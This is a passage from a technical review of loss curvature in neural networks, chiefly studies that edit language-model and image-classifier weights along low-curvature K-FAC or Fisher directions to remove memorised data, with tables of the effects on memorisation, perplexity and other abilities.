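| 80% | 5.2–6.5% |
| 90% | 8.4–10% |

A single quadratic function can describe the loss over a substantial stretch of training late in a run, but early on it fails almost at once. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during these runs, so smaller steps may partly explain the difference. Some of the error came from the cross-entropy function rather than the network. When Meterez and colleagues linearized only the network and kept the exact cross-entropy, predictions made from the 80% mark stayed accurate for 7.1% to 9.0% of training.

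One study used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, in place of the Hessian. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum of its training loss. The smaller eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix followed a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to 1/i. Like the spectra in Pythia-1B, this tail had no obvious cutoff between constrained and free directions.

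### Editing weights by their curvature

Curvature might still help sort directions even where it cannot predict the exact effect of removing them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature directions from language models and image classifiers to see which abilities got worse. They expected the models to lose memorised training data first.

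For each weight matrix W they edited, the procedure was:

1. Run the model on a sample of data, about 20 million tokens for the language models, and calculate the K-FAC matrices A for activations and S for gradients.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of S, and write W as a sum of the rank-one matrices uᵢvⱼᵀ with coefficients uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
3. Give each of these matrices a curvature equal to the product of its two eigenvalues.
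4. Keep the matrices with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

For example, if A has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and S has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. They total 20, so keeping 60% of the curvature means keeping only the matrix with curvature 12.

The main test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in two weight matrices in each of three feedforward layers. They compared this edit with two others. BalancedSubnet (BSN) uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The other uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to remove the weakest directions of the weight matrices, without measuring curvature.

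The first test set contained passages from the training data that the model could complete word for word. The second contained famous historical quotations, which the researchers did not use to train or tune any of the edits. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures performance on ordinary text, and lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages reproduced | Quotations reproduced | Perplexity |
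|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

K-FAC removed far more of the unseen quotations than BSN did, but SVD did about as well as K-FAC, so this result alone is weak evidence that curvature is the right way to sort the directions. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, where 28% of the quotations remained after K-FAC and 40% after SVD.

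The K-FAC edit also did better than SVD on an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels replaced at random. Both edits cut the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 82% to 3.5%. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after SVD. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD.

The edit was substantial and removed more than degenerate directions. By K-FAC's estimate, the removed directions could hold up to 40% of the curvature in each matrix. The rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.18 per token, above the limit of 0.1 that Ji and colleagues set for preserved predictions. The results support using curvature to rank directions, but they do not test whether the quadratic approximation predicts the loss after the edit.

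### Abilities that suffered

Memorised text was not the only thing the language model lost. Merullo and colleagues compared its scores on a range of tasks before and after the K-FAC edit:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
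| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The K-FAC edit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. BSN lowered accuracy much less, to 61.0%. The K-FAC edit also affected rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

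So the model was clearly using the low-curvature directions. They looked flat because the Fisher matrix is an average over inputs. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every input, while another has a curvature of 100 on one input in 1,000 and zero on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so the edit would remove the second direction first. By the quadratic approximation, a step of length 1 along the second direction raises the average loss by only 0.05, but raises the loss by 50 on the inputs where its curvature is 100.

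This also reconciles the result with earlier findings that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorised examples. Each example has its own steep directions, which contribute little to the curvature of the average loss, while curvature along directions that many inputs share adds up.

This problem arises even if the loss is exactly quadratic, so higher-order terms would not solve it. As the scale of loss goes to zero, the learning coefficient counts both directions in the example as full constraints, but at a coarser scale it too would omit the rare one. Finding rarely used mechanisms requires looking at inputs separately, as parameter decomposition methods do.

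The function of the removed directions is less clear. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model got worse at arithmetic because it had memorised sums or because arithmetic relies on a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. They used memorised examples to choose which layers to edit. They also expect that further training could bring back some of the memorised text.

### Tests with other data and an exact Fisher matrix

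*Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that memorised examples have their own directions. The study measured whether training Pythia models on other data would push their weights in directions that affect a memorised passage. For passages that appeared at most five times in the training data, the average alignment was close to zero, which may explain why the model did not forget them. But it was also close to zero for comparable passages that the model had not memorised, so this independence is not specific to memorisation.

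Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the editing experiment on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only the top 45 or so eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy on real images was near its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on. The separation is therefore not caused by the K-FAC approximation. But in the last layer, accuracy on real images and on noise rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so no cutoff could separate the two.

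Small transformers were trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. They first learned to handle new rules, then became worse at this as they memorised the rules used in training. Removing low-curvature directions from one feedforward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Doing the same to the attention layer in that block made the model worse.

The choice of data for the Fisher matrix also mattered. In another test, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. When they calculated the Fisher matrix on only the correctly labelled images, its top eigenvectors in one of the later layers separated what the network had learned from what it had memorised. The separation was much weaker when they included the mislabelled images, because directions that the network used to memorise those images then contributed to the average curvature.
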